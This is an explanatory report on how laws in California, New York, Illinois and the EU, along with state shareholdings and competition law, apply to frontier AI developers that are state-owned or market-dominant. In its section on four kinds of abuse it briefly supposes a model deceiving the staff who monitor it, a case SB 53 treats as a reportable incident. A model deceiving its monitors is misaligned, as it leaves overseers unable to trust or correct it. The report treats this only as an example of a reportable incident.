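# Regulating frontier AI developers that are state-owned or market-dominant

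## Frontier developers, their regulators and the abuses at issue

A frontier developer, or lab, is an organisation that trains artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest capability available at the time. Since 2024 the European Union and three American states have enacted laws aimed at these developers. Under these laws, a public body applies rules to a private firm, and the two have separate owners, budgets and interests. This arrangement is poorly suited to a developer that the state owns or directs, because the state then applies the rules to itself. It is also poorly suited to a developer that dominates its market when the government has come to rely on what it sells. Governments have faced both situations before, in telephones, electricity and nuclear power, and much of the evidence on how to handle them comes from those industries.

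### Frontier models and who builds them

American statutes define a frontier model by the amount of computation used to train it. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, defines it as a foundation model (one that learns from a broad set of data and that users can adapt to many tasks) trained with more than 10²⁶ elementary calculations, including those used in later fine-tuning. A chip rated at 10¹⁵ calculations a second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100, would need about 8,000 years to reach that threshold if it sustained 40 per cent of its rated speed, and 100,000 such chips would need about a month.

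A lab therefore has to pay for a very large data centre, its power, scarce chips and even scarcer specialists before it has anything to sell, and few organisations can afford to. At the end of 2026 the main American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, with DeepSeek, Alibaba and other Chinese companies close behind. Mondaq's legal commentary *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* says a handful of models have been trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. That growth need not mean many more developers, since one lab can release several models a year.

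### Statutes, agencies and competition authorities

A statute is a law passed by a legislature. A regulator, usually called an agency in the United States, is a public body that applies rules to firms, for example by licensing them, inspecting them or demanding reports. Agencies make rules, which bind everyone in a class, and issue orders, which bind a named party.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act divides enforcement between an office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which implements the Act, and the attorney general, the state's chief legal officer. Under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which gave the Act its final form, a large developer must file a statement of who owns it and whom to contact. If it fails to file, the office may hold a hearing and order it to pay $1,000 a day. The office cannot impose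 penalties for more serious breaches, such as hiding a serious incident. For those, the attorney general must bring a civil action and ask a court for the penalty.

An executive order is a president's instruction to the agencies under him. Executive Order 14365 of December 2025 directed the US attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither a president nor an agency can erase a state law by decree (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). The order could lead to lawsuits, but only judges or Congress could override the state laws.

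A competition authority enforces competition law across all industries. It investigates firms that may have gained or used market power unlawfully, and it reviews mergers. The European Commission does this work for the European Union, and the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department's Antitrust Division share it in the United States. Competition law gives these bodies no general power over product safety.

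### Four kinds of abuse

Most of legislators' and critics' fears about powerful developers, and about governments with such developers at their disposal, fall into four kinds. These kinds call for different remedies.

Market abuse means exploiting customers or excluding rivals. In October 2025 Meta changed the terms of WhatsApp's business interface to bar companies whose main product is an AI assistant from offering it there, while Meta's own assistant stayed in the app. The European Commission opened an antitrust investigation that December. Any harm in such a case would fall on competitors and eventually on users, who would have fewer assistants to choose from and might pay more.

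A developer may also neglect or conceal dangers. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but published its report on the model's safety tests only some weeks later, although it had signed international commitments the year before to report publicly on such matters. Google called the release experimental, and the case is mild. It would be more serious if a lab discovered, outside any test, that its model had been deceiving the staff who monitor it, and kept quiet. SB 53 counts such deception as a "critical safety incident", which the lab must report, if it shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

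Leverage is the use of a needed model to extract something from the public or the government. The best recent example comes from spaceflight. In June 2025 President Trump suggested cancelling the government contracts of Elon Musk's companies, and Musk replied that SpaceX would begin to decommission Dragon, the capsule NASA relied on to carry its crews to the International Space Station. He withdrew the threat within hours. AI labs can already withhold their models in a comparable way. Anthropic said that its Mythos model was too powerful a cyberweapon to release to the public, according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). Anthropic's stated reason was safety, which may well have been a good reason, but an owner who can decide who receives such a tool can also attach conditions to it.

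State misuse occurs when a government uses a developer against citizens, critics or competitors. After the September 2001 attacks, AT&T and other American telephone companies gave the National Security Agency access to customers' communications without court warrants. Customers sued, but in 2008 Congress granted the companies retroactive immunity and the suits failed. A lab whose assistant answers millions of people's questions about their health, debts and politics would have more revealing records to hand over than the telephone companies had.

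### The binding laws at the end of 2026

Four laws, three American and one European, impose duties on frontier developers as such. The American laws all set a threshold of 10²⁶ calculations and reserve their heavier duties for "large" developers, those that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The European Union's AI Act covers every general-purpose model and imposes further duties on those with "systemic risk", which it presumes above 10²⁵ calculations. Mondaq notes that this lower threshold covers more models.

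| Law | Enforcer | Threshold | Date of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | European Commission, through its AI Office | All general-purpose models; further duties above 10²⁵ calculations | Duties from 2 August 2025; Commission fines from 2 August 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | Attorney General; the Office of Emergency Services receives reports | 10²⁶ calculations; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | January 2026 |
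| New York, RAISE Act | Attorney General; an office in the Department of Financial Services oversees | As in California | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Attorney General; the state's emergency management agency receives reports | As in California | 1 January 2027; safety frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |

In late 2026, New York and Illinois had enacted frontier AI laws but were not yet enforcing them. Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). By November the state had opened a portal where large labs, including OpenAI and Anthropic, must register by 1 January (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*). On 17 November, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit dedicated to enforcing the Act (Crowell & Moring, *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI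 Enforcement Unit*, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315 in July.

The three states hold about a fifth of the American population but, on their lawmakers' estimate, some 40 per cent of the country's AI market. Their laws also apply to labs based elsewhere whose models operate in the state, so commentators speak of a de facto national standard. As of 2 December 2026, the country still had no comprehensive federal legislation, according to Keith (2026) in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. The nearest candidate is the FRONTIER Act, a House bill with the same threshold of 10²⁶. As introduced in July, it would have barred states from placing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the bill's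 Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, proposed on 19 November to let stricter state laws survive. Her Republican co-author has not yet agreed to the change. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on AI safety, but it is voluntary and cannot be enforced in court, as NDTV Profit (2026) reported in *'Robust Internal Control'*.

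The state laws deal almost entirely with neglect and concealment. They require large labs to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, and Illinois also requires them to hire an outside auditor each year. The laws address "catastrophic risk", which SB 53 defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Only certain kinds of incident count, such as help with a biological weapon or an autonomous cyberattack. A lab that tripled its prices, cut off a ministry during a contract dispute or passed its users' conversations to the police would not breach any of these duties by doing so. The definition also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, which makes the laws less useful against misuse by the state. It is doubtful that the laws bind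 a government-owned lab, at least in New York and Illinois, where the definition of a covered "person" ends with "any other nongovernmental organization".

Penalties under the state laws are small for firms of this size. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* caps them at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and New York has the same caps. For a lab with annual revenue of $20 billion, a $3 million penalty is 0.015 per cent of the total. The European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, or $600 million for the same lab.

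### Why ownership and dominance strain regulation

Regulation ordinarily depends on officials who lose nothing by penalising a firm and can judge its conduct without relying on the firm's own account. State ownership undermines the first condition, because the government chooses the lab's directors, shares in its profits and takes the blame for its failures. A finding of wrongdoing therefore embarrasses the people who must approve it. A fine also loses much of its force, because the money moves from one public account to another.

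Dominance erodes a regulator's independence more slowly than state ownership does, by making the regulator depend on the developer. Two provisions in the new state laws show on a small scale how this could happen. SB 53 requires each large lab to describe how it takes account of "industry-consensus best practices". No lab fully controls that standard while there are five at the frontier, but if there were only one, the standard would be that lab's own practices. New York and Illinois recover the cost of administering their laws from the large developers in pro rata shares. Five equal developers would each pay a fifth, whereas a lone developer would pay the whole cost, which would give the regulator its own reason to keep that developer in the state.

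The larger worry is that a regulator's strongest sanction, stopping a lab from operating a dangerous model, becomes hard to use once hospitals, banks and the government's own departments depend on that model.

Nvidia shows how close a government can come to a firm it polices. The company is the world's leading AI chipmaker and needs federal licences to sell its advanced chips to China. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the board reinstated him eleven days later, after President Trump and Vice President JD Vance pressed the directors to do so. The government thus took sides over who should run a company it is supposed to supervise. The episode does not prove that the relationship affected any licensing decision, and congressional committees have only begun to look into it.

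Other evidence from 2026 points the other way. When Pritzker signed SB 315, he complained that many in Washington "are captive to special interests that profit from the industry having no regulation". Yet the Illinois House had passed the bill unanimously, and TechNet, an industry coalition, had failed to get its audit requirement removed. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill, though developers may support a rule because it is sound or because it demands little of them. But the three states legislated while several labs were competing for the same customers, and a state in that position has little reason to fear losing the technology if it offends one lab.

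## What makes a developer state-owned or state-controlled

A developer is state-owned if the state holds enough of its shares to control it. It is state-controlled if the state can direct or veto its important decisions, whoever owns the shares. A state's influence over a company does not always match its shareholding. The US government owned no part of Nvidia when it pressed the directors to reinstate Jensen Huang in November 2026. It owns nearly a tenth of Intel but has agreed to vote as the directors recommend.

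### The range from ownership to orders

| Relationship | What the state can decide | What it cannot decide |
|---|---|---|
| Full ownership | Directors, budget, research priorities, who may use the model | Whether the researchers stay |
| Majority stake | Directors and most shareholder votes | Changes that need more than a simple majority |
| Minority stake | How to cast its own votes, if the shares carry any | Anything the other shareholders and the board oppose |
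| Golden share | Whether to block the decisions named in its terms | What the company does instead, and everything the terms leave out |
| Dependence on state contracts, compute or permits | Whether to buy, supply or license, and on what conditions | The conduct of a firm willing to go without |
| Direct order | The particular act that a statute lets it command | Anything beyond the statute |

The rows are not in order of strength. A golden share, which gives the state a veto over named company decisions, can constrain a lab more than a 10 per cent stake. An essential permit may constrain it more than either. For example, Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’* reports that since January 2026 a US rule has made sales of certain AI chips to China conditional on paying the government a share of the proceeds.

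Developers that governments own outright are well behind the frontier. For example, two Swiss federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released a model called Apertus in September 2025. They trained its larger version, which has 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), on 15 trillion tokens (fragments of words). At the usual estimate of six calculations per parameter per token, training took about 6 × 10²⁴ calculations, a sixteenth of the threshold in the American state laws.

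### American stakes and proposals

CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* reports that, by a Cato Institute count, the second Trump administration had taken stakes in 41 companies by early December 2026. Earlier administrations bought into companies mostly during wars and crises and with approval from Congress, as in the bank rescues of 2008. Congress did not approve the recent purchases, and analysts regard the legal authority for many of them as untested, according to Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*. The terms of the Intel and U.S. Steel deals show what a government might ask of a frontier AI developer, though neither company trains frontier models.

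In August 2025 the US government agreed to pay $8.9 billion for 9.9 per cent of Intel, using grants it had already awarded to the company. It took no board seat and no right to inside information, and it promised to vote with the board on almost everything. It also received a warrant to buy a further 5 per cent at a fixed price, which it can use only if Intel's share of its own chip-manufacturing business falls below 51 per cent. Intel may still sell that business, but doing so would dilute its other shareholders' stakes. The terms therefore discourage a sale without giving the government a vote on it. The government's stake has also risen in value, to roughly $41 billion in the second half of 2026 according to Mint, after a peak of $61 billion.

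U.S. Steel is state-controlled in the matters covered by the US government's golden share, although a Japanese company owns it. Nippon Steel bought the whole company in June 2025, and the government took the single share as a condition of letting the sale proceed. The share pays nothing, but under its terms U.S. Steel needs the president's consent to move its headquarters from Pittsburgh, shift production or jobs abroad, or cut the $11 billion of investment that Nippon promised. That September the company planned to stop processing steel at its plant in Granite City, Illinois. It reversed the decision after the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, reportedly warned that the government would use its veto. A similar share in an AI lab could cover a sale to foreign buyers or the withdrawal of a model from public services. It would give the government no power over prices or sloppy testing unless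 its terms named them.

OpenAI has considered something closer to the Intel model. In July, Chivers (2026) reported in *OpenAI considers giving US government 5% stake* that the company was considering offering the government a 5% stake, which might improve its relations with the administration and head off public hostility. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, also suggested that the other leading labs put similar stakes into a government-run fund, according to Mint. White House officials disagreed about where any shares should go. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted them to seed investment accounts for children, while Lutnick preferred a sovereign wealth fund, according to TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants*. In the autumn, TIME asked President Trump whether the government would take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, and he answered "I might", according to CoinGape's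 *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. By early December, neither OpenAI nor the government had announced a deal.

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in the U.S. Senate on 18 June 2026. The bill would give the public a 50% stake, with voting rights, in companies with more than $200 million in annual AI revenue, through a tax paid in shares. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million to the government, halving every existing owner's percentage stake. The rule would apply to each class of shares separately, so founders could not keep control through a special class with extra votes. Google and other firms with mixed businesses would first have to separate their AI operations from the rest.

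A seven-member commission inside the Treasury would vote the public's shares and fill as many board seats as those shares allowed. The president would appoint its members from lists supplied by congressional leaders, and could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The commission's representatives on company boards could put public safety or workers' welfare ahead of profit, and other shareholders could not sue them for it. With exactly half the votes, the commission could block any decision that needs a majority, but it would need at least one other shareholder's support to pass one.

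The financial side of the plan is less convincing. Sanders expects a fund of about $7 trillion to distribute 5 per cent a year, or about $350 billion, which is roughly $1,000 for each American. The fund could not sell its shares. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reports that he expects company dividends to supply the money, though he concedes that many AI firms make no profit. Since the fund would own only half the shares, the companies would have to pay about $700 billion a year in dividends for the fund to receive $350 billion.

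The bill has not advanced. A summer record on BillTrack50, a legislative tracking site, lists one sponsor and no action since the bill was introduced and referred to the Senate Finance Committee on the same day. When Sanders called AI a national emergency in a Senate speech in December, The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders Declares AI to Be a “National Emergency”* still described the ownership bill only as introduced. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027. Sanders plans to reintroduce a different AI bill next year, which would suspend the development of advanced AI, according to HotNews.ro's *Senatorul american Bernie Sanders va declara Inteligența Artificială drept urgență națională*.

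### State shareholders in China, the Gulf and India

Chinese authorities gain board seats at technology companies by buying small stakes, usually about 1 per cent, known as "special management shares". In April 2021 a company owned by three state bodies bought 1 per cent of the ByteDance subsidiary that holds licences for Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, and appointed one of the subsidiary's three directors. One of the buyer's three owners was a fund set up by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. ByteDance has since become one of China's main AI developers, and the same regulator decides whether its chatbots may serve the Chinese public.

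Chinese cities invest in AI labs mainly to attract industry. Zhipu, a Beijing lab, raised a billion yuan from investors backed by the city of Hangzhou in March 2025, and another 500 million from a conglomerate owned by the city of Zhuhai. Neither investment made Zhipu state-owned. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that Beijing has little need to seize its labs, because it can already steer them through model registration, data rules, procurement and access to computing power. A seizure might also drive away the engineers and slow the work that make a lab valuable.

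Gulf governments own developers at home and buy minority stakes in developers abroad. Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund launched Humain, which builds Arabic-language models and data centres, in May 2025. MGX, an Abu Dhabi state investor, invested in OpenAI in 2024, and Qatar's sovereign fund invested in Anthropic the following year. These investors do not regulate the American labs they part-own, so they do not have the conflict of interest that arises when a regulator is also an owner. They could still use their money to seek favours, such as data centres on their own territory.

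India's government has supplied the domestic developer Sarvam AI with subsidised compute, and reports suggest it could take a small stake in return (Kalash, 2026, *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*). A minority stake on those terms would compensate the state for support already given, but would give it little say in what the company does next.

### When the law treats a company as the state

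The US Constitution's guarantees of free speech, due process and freedom from unreasonable searches apply to governments, not private companies. A lab that counts as part of the government could not refuse a user because of their politics, but a private lab generally could.

The leading American test comes from *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995). Amtrak, the national passenger railway, had rejected Michael Lebron's billboard attacking the Coors brewing family, which was to be displayed in New York's Pennsylvania Station, because it was political. The statute that created Amtrak declared that it was not a government agency, but the Supreme Court held that Congress could not free a company from the First Amendment by labelling it private. A corporation is part of the government for First Amendment purposes if the government created it by special law, to further governmental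 objectives, and keeps permanent authority to appoint a majority of its directors. At the time, the president appointed six of Amtrak's nine directors.

The word "permanent" can decide whether a company counts as a government actor. The government took control of the mortgage company Fannie Mae in 2008 and acquired the right to buy 79.9 per cent of its common stock. In 2017, after nine years of government control, a federal appeals court still held that Fannie Mae was not a government actor, because the control was in principle temporary.

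The European Union's test has a different purpose, which is to decide which bodies count as the state when individuals enforce a directive. A directive requires member states to pass a law, and if a state fails to do so, individuals can generally enforce the directive only against the state itself. In *Foster v British Gas* (1990), women whom British Gas had forced to retire at 60, five years before men, relied on a directive against sex discrimination. The Court of Justice held that they could do so against a body that the state had made responsible for providing a public service under state control, and that had special powers to provide it. In *Farrell v Whitty* (2017), the court explained that a body need not meet all these conditions, and that state authority or control can be enough.

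The EU's AI Act is a regulation and binds private labs without any national law, so *Foster* matters mainly for directives. Member states had to put the new Product Liability Directive, which covers software, into national law by 9 December 2026. In a country that missed the deadline, an injured user could try to rely on the directive against a state-owned lab but not against a private one.

| Lab | *Lebron* | *Foster* |
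|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent non-voting stake | Private: the state appoints no directors | Private, unless the state separately gives the lab a public task and special powers |
| Golden share | Private: a veto is no power to appoint a majority | Uncertain: a broad veto might amount to control, a narrow one probably would not |
| Wholly owned | State, if Congress created the lab and the government keeps the right to appoint its board; less certain if the government bought an existing company | State, almost certainly |

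The 50 per cent government stake that Sanders proposed would probably fail the *Lebron* test too. Congress would not have created the companies, and half the shares do not guarantee a majority of the directors. The government could therefore block any important vote at OpenAI while OpenAI's users had no constitutional rights against the company. A separate doctrine would give them some protection by treating a private firm's act as the government's if officials compelled it. But a user would have to prove compulsion in each case, which would be hard because pressure applied in a boardroom leaves little evidence.

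### The case for and against public ownership

Developers trained their models on books, journalism, code and conversations that the public produced, mostly without payment, so Sanders argues that the public is owed a share of the proceeds. He also argues that a public shareholder could stop a harmful decision before the company carried it out. The commission would use its votes "to block decisions that hurt the American people", according to a summary quoted in AP's *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership of AI* (2026). Only the second argument requires the public to hold votes, because a tax or royalty would satisfy the first just as well as ownership.

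In his 2023 essay *AI and Trust*, security expert Bruce Schneier called for governments, universities or non-profit groups to build public models that anyone could use and build upon. This would not require taking over a company. He worries that people will come to treat an assistant as a friend when it serves the company that sells it. A public model would be accountable to voters and give users an alternative. The idea seems practical on a modest scale, judging by Apertus. A public lab at the frontier would cost far more, but without one, a public alternative offers little protection to users who need the most capable model.

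Opponents of nationalisation fear the concentration of power as much as inefficiency. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, argued in 2023 against moving the most advanced AI research into a single government-run or international facility, partly because such a body would be dangerous. This is a serious objection to a state monopoly but a much weaker one to Schneier's proposal, which would add a developer to the market.

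American Action Forum, another free-market group, objects more narrowly to the Sanders bill. American antitrust law bars one person from serving as a director of two competing companies, because that person could easily align the companies' conduct. The commission would place representatives with identical instructions on the boards of all the large labs. The bill does forbid the commission to coordinate competitors, but a court would struggle to distinguish coordination from several directors each following the same mandate. This seems a serious flaw in the bill. Limiting each public shareholder to one or two labs would remove it, but the state would then have favourites among the labs.

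### Control without shares

Some observers expect governments to gain more control over labs without buying them, a process known as soft nationalisation. The Cairo Review describes three stages. First, labs report their safety tests, large computing clusters and incidents to the government. Officials then gain a say over some training runs and releases. Finally, the labs do classified work in secure facilities and give the state priority access to computing capacity. The government would seize labs outright only if these measures failed or a crisis occurred.

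There is good evidence for the first stage. President Biden's October 2023 executive order used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make developers report safety tests. A June 2026 order lets labs voluntarily give the government access to new models for 30 days before release. Evidence for the second stage is thinner. The main example is the government's temporary restriction of Anthropic's Fable 5 model, also in June 2026. The military's wish for dependable access could lead to further state control. Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons led to an open dispute in early 2026.

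The trend can also reverse, as it did when President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office. And the thesis is hard to refute if its terms are loose. Kalash counts subsidies, procurement and export controls as forms of nationalisation and concludes that the nationalisation of AI has already begun. That definition is too broad, because it would mean the United States nationalised Boeing decades ago. A better test is whether officials can force a lab to release, withhold or change a model. In 2026 they sometimes could, under powers whose limits were unsettled.

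### The shareholder that writes the rules

A state that owns shares in a lab gains when the lab's profits rise, and lenient regulation can raise them. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, quoted by CBS News, compares such a government to a referee with "a personal stake in the teams". OpenAI was seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion in the autumn of 2026. At that valuation, a government with a 5 per cent stake would hold shares worth $70 billion, and it would lose $7 billion on paper if a safety rule reduced the company's value by a tenth.

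The US government already takes 21 per cent of corporate profits in tax, so it has a financial interest in every profitable company, whether or not it owns shares. Owning a stake gives it a reason to prefer one company to another. If a decision shifts a billion dollars of profit from Google to OpenAI, tax receipts barely change, but a government that owns part of OpenAI alone gains. Altman's suggestion that all the leading labs contribute stakes would remove much of the reason to favour one of them over another, but the government would still have a reason to protect them against newcomers.

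Kalash thinks careful design can contain the conflict. He would place the shares in a separate fund, away from any ministry that regulates or buys AI, and limit or suspend their votes. Any directors would be independent and have a purely financial mandate. The company would get no exemption from competition, liability or safety law, and no promise of a rescue. He acknowledges that a lab might volunteer for this arrangement because a small stake could cost it less than strict regulation or a forced break-up.

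These safeguards would stop a minister from using the shares to give orders, and would separate the officials who manage the investment from those who write the rules. The government would still care about the share price. This matters most if the fund pays citizens directly, as Sanders proposes. The payments would depend on the fund's market value, so a rule that lowered the value of AI companies would also shrink every voter's cheque. Sanders says the public could not lose anything because it would pay nothing for the shares, but households would soon count on the money.

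Norway's sovereign wealth fund, which Sanders cites as a precedent, avoids most of this difficulty. TAG24 notes that it may own no more than 10 per cent of any listed company. It also invests only outside Norway, so the Norwegian government seldom regulates the companies whose shares the fund holds. If an American fund held shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, however, Washington would regulate nearly everything the fund owned.

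## What makes a developer dominant

A lab can be hard for a government to discipline even if the government owns no part of it. If customers have no alternative, the lab can raise prices or neglect quality without losing much business. Competition lawyers call this position dominance in Europe and monopoly power in the United States, where courts usually require a larger market share to find it.

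### The legal definitions

Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids firms from abusing a dominant position. In *United Brands* (1978), the EU's Court of Justice defined dominance as economic strength that lets a firm prevent effective competition, because it can act to an appreciable extent independently of its competitors, customers and consumers. A firm can be dominant without being a monopoly, as United Brands was with 40 to 45 per cent of banana sales in the relevant market.

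In *Hoffmann-La Roche* (1979), the court held that a very large market share held for some time is by itself evidence of dominance, except in unusual circumstances. In *AKZO* (1991), it applied that presumption to a share of 50 per cent. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 102* (2026) treat dominance as generally unlikely below 40 per cent unless, for example, customers depend on the firm or its rivals lack capacity. Capacity could matter in AI, because a lab with an excellent model but too few chips cannot take on customers who want to leave a competitor.

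Officials also look at what keeps newcomers out. The European Commission lists barriers including economies of scale, preferential access to inputs, the ability to hire and keep talent, and data that others cannot replicate. A firm can be dominant while losing money, which matters for AI labs. Fideres, an economic consultancy, cites a forecast that Anthropic would lose about $14 billion in 2026.

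In the United States, the Supreme Court defined monopoly power in *United States v. Grinnell* (1966) as "the power to control prices or exclude competition". Grinnell had 87 per cent of the market for monitored alarm services that insurers accredited. In an earlier case against the aluminium producer Alcoa, Judge Learned Hand wrote that 90 per cent was enough for a monopoly, that 60 or 64 per cent was doubtful and that 33 per cent was certainly too little. An American court would therefore probably not call a lab with a lasting 55 per cent share a monopolist, although European authorities would presume that it was dominant.

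Holding such power is lawful in both systems. Under *Grinnell*, a firm commits an offence only if it also acquired or kept its power wilfully, rather than through a better product, business skill or historical accident. EU law lets a firm become dominant on its merits, but then gives it a special responsibility not to distort competition, for example by excluding rivals. A lab that outlasted all its competitors only by building better models would have broken neither law.

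### Drawing the boundaries of a market

An authority must decide which products belong to a market before it can calculate market shares. The usual method is the small-price-rise test, which competition lawyers call SSNIP, for "small but significant and non-transitory increase in price". Suppose an authority starts with paid access to frontier models through an API, an interface that lets other companies' software send requests to a model. It imagines that a single firm controls all such access and raises the price by 5 or 10 per cent for about a year. If the increase would be unprofitable because too many customers would leave, the proposed market is too narrow. The authority then adds the closest substitute and repeats the test until the increase would be profitable.

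For example, suppose the imaginary monopolist sells 100 units of access at $10 each, and each unit costs $4 to provide. It earns $600 before fixed costs. If it raised its price by 5 per cent, it would earn $6.50 a unit, so it would need to sell just over 92 units to earn as much as before. If customers moved 12 units to open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, it would earn only $572. The authority would therefore add open-weight models to the market.

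Whether the market includes open-weight models can settle a case. A lab that sells 60 of the 100 units in a market without them has a 60 per cent share. If suppliers of open-weight models sell another 60 units, including them cuts the lab's share to 37.5 per cent. European authorities would presume dominance at the first share and generally doubt it at the second.

This test is hard to apply to free products, because a 5 per cent increase in a price of zero is still zero, and most people who use ChatGPT do not pay for it. An authority can instead imagine a small fall in quality, such as slower answers or more advertising, but there is no agreed way to measure a 5 per cent fall in the quality of an assistant. When a product is free, the European Commission accepts numbers of users or intensity of use in place of sales. This helps an authority to calculate market shares, but not to decide which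 products compete.

AI prices also fall quickly. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, note that OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 at $1.25 per million input tokens, an eighth of the $10 that the less capable o3 had cost earlier that year. If prices halve every eight months, the decline cancels out a 5 per cent increase within about 17 days. A monopolist in such a market might never raise its price, but could let it fall more slowly than its costs. An authority would then have to estimate the lower price that competition would have produced.

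Many customers also pay for several models at once. If a company treats Claude and ChatGPT as interchangeable, each developer limits what the other can charge. But if the company uses one for code and the other for mathematics, each developer may have considerable power over its own speciality. Usage figures can look the same in both cases, so an authority would need to know what customers did when one model became more expensive or worse.

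Defining the market is also harder if a firm has already used its power to raise prices. In 1956 the Supreme Court found that du Pont, which made about 75 per cent of the cellophane sold in the United States, had no monopoly, because cellophane was less than 20 per cent of flexible packaging. Critics replied that du Pont might already have raised its price so high that customers were ready to switch to wax paper. The Commission warns against this "cellophane fallacy" in its guidelines. The problem would matter less for AI labs while they are cutting prices than for a lab that had faced no rivals for years.

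### The concentration index

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index measures how concentrated a whole market is. As the Congressional Research Service (2024) explains, one squares each firm's percentage share and adds the results. For four labs with shares of 45, 30, 16 and 9 per cent, the calculation is:

45² + 30² + 16² + 9² = 2,025 + 900 + 256 + 81 = 3,262

If the labs with 30 and 16 per cent merged, their combined share of 46 per cent would contribute 2,116 to the index instead of 1,156, raising it by 960 to 4,222.

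Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, the agencies presume that a merger between competitors is unlawful if it leaves the index above 1,800 and raises it by more than 100. This merger would easily exceed both limits, and it would also have exceeded the previous limits of 2,500 and 200. The companies could still try to rebut the presumption. The second Trump administration kept the 2023 guidelines, as The Global Legal Post reports, and lawyers were still using them in the third quarter of 2026, according to Mondaq's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026).

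The index does not show whether any firm is dominant. In the example it is 3,262, but no lab has the 50 per cent market share at which European law presumes dominance. A market with one firm at 50 per cent and fifty firms at 1 per cent each would have a lower index, 2,550, even though the largest firm would be presumed dominant.

### Share, inputs and capability

A company can get power from a large market share, control of an input that others need, or a capability lead, and it can have one without the others. A lab may serve most consumers because its app came first or because phone makers preinstall it, even if a rival has a better model.

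Companies that train no frontier models can still control inputs that the labs need. TSMC of Taiwan manufactures nearly all the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only ASML of the Netherlands makes. Goldstein and Salib, who doubt that labs have much market power, accept that these markets look substantially more concentrated than the market for models. Some labs supply themselves. Fideres notes that Google owns its AI chips, its cloud service, the Gemini models and their distribution channels. Other firms build products on labs' models, so a lab with a modest share of all users may still be indispensable to some of those firms.

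A capability lead is the hardest of these to fit into competition law. Suppose a lab trains a model far better than any on sale and keeps it for internal use. It continues to sell an older model, which has 15 per cent of the market. Its staff use the new one to find flaws in other companies' software, trade on financial markets and develop a still better successor. The lab could become extremely powerful, but an authority that measured market share by sales would count only the older model's 15 per cent.

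The legal definitions do not help much here. Under *United Brands*, an authority would have to show that the lab can act independently of its customers, but the new model has none. Under *Grinnell*, monopoly power is the power to control prices or exclude competition. The model has no price to control, although the lab might use it to exclude competitors. In markets with heavy research spending, the European Commission can treat a firm's research spending or patent count as evidence of its position. It could also wait until the lab dominated another market, such as software security, by selling what the model produced, but by then the lab might have had its advantage for years.

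In 2026 Anthropic withheld Mythos from the public, which shows that a lab's best model may not be its best-selling one. The state AI laws handle this better than competition law does. SB 53's computation threshold covers a lab whether or not it sells the model, although a lab funded by investors rather than sales could avoid the heavier duties, which depend on revenue.

### How concentrated the frontier is

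The best available figures measure different things. Similarweb, a data company, estimates visits to websites, which is a rough guide to consumer use. Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm, surveyed about 500 American decision-makers in late 2025 to estimate what businesses spend on models.

| What it measures | Finding | Method | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of use | ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini together rose from about 85 per cent in 2025 to 91 per cent in 2026 | Fideres took the shares from a statistics website | No explanation of how the website counted use |
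| Consumer visits | ChatGPT had about 65 per cent and Gemini 21 per cent in January 2026 | Similarweb estimated web traffic | Leaves out phone apps |
| Enterprise spending | Anthropic had 40 per cent, OpenAI 27 per cent and Google 21 per cent in 2025 | Menlo Ventures surveyed buyers | Menlo is an investor in Anthropic |
| Model capability | About four labs at the frontier, with others about six months behind | Goldstein and Salib compared published models | Leaves out models that labs keep to themselves |

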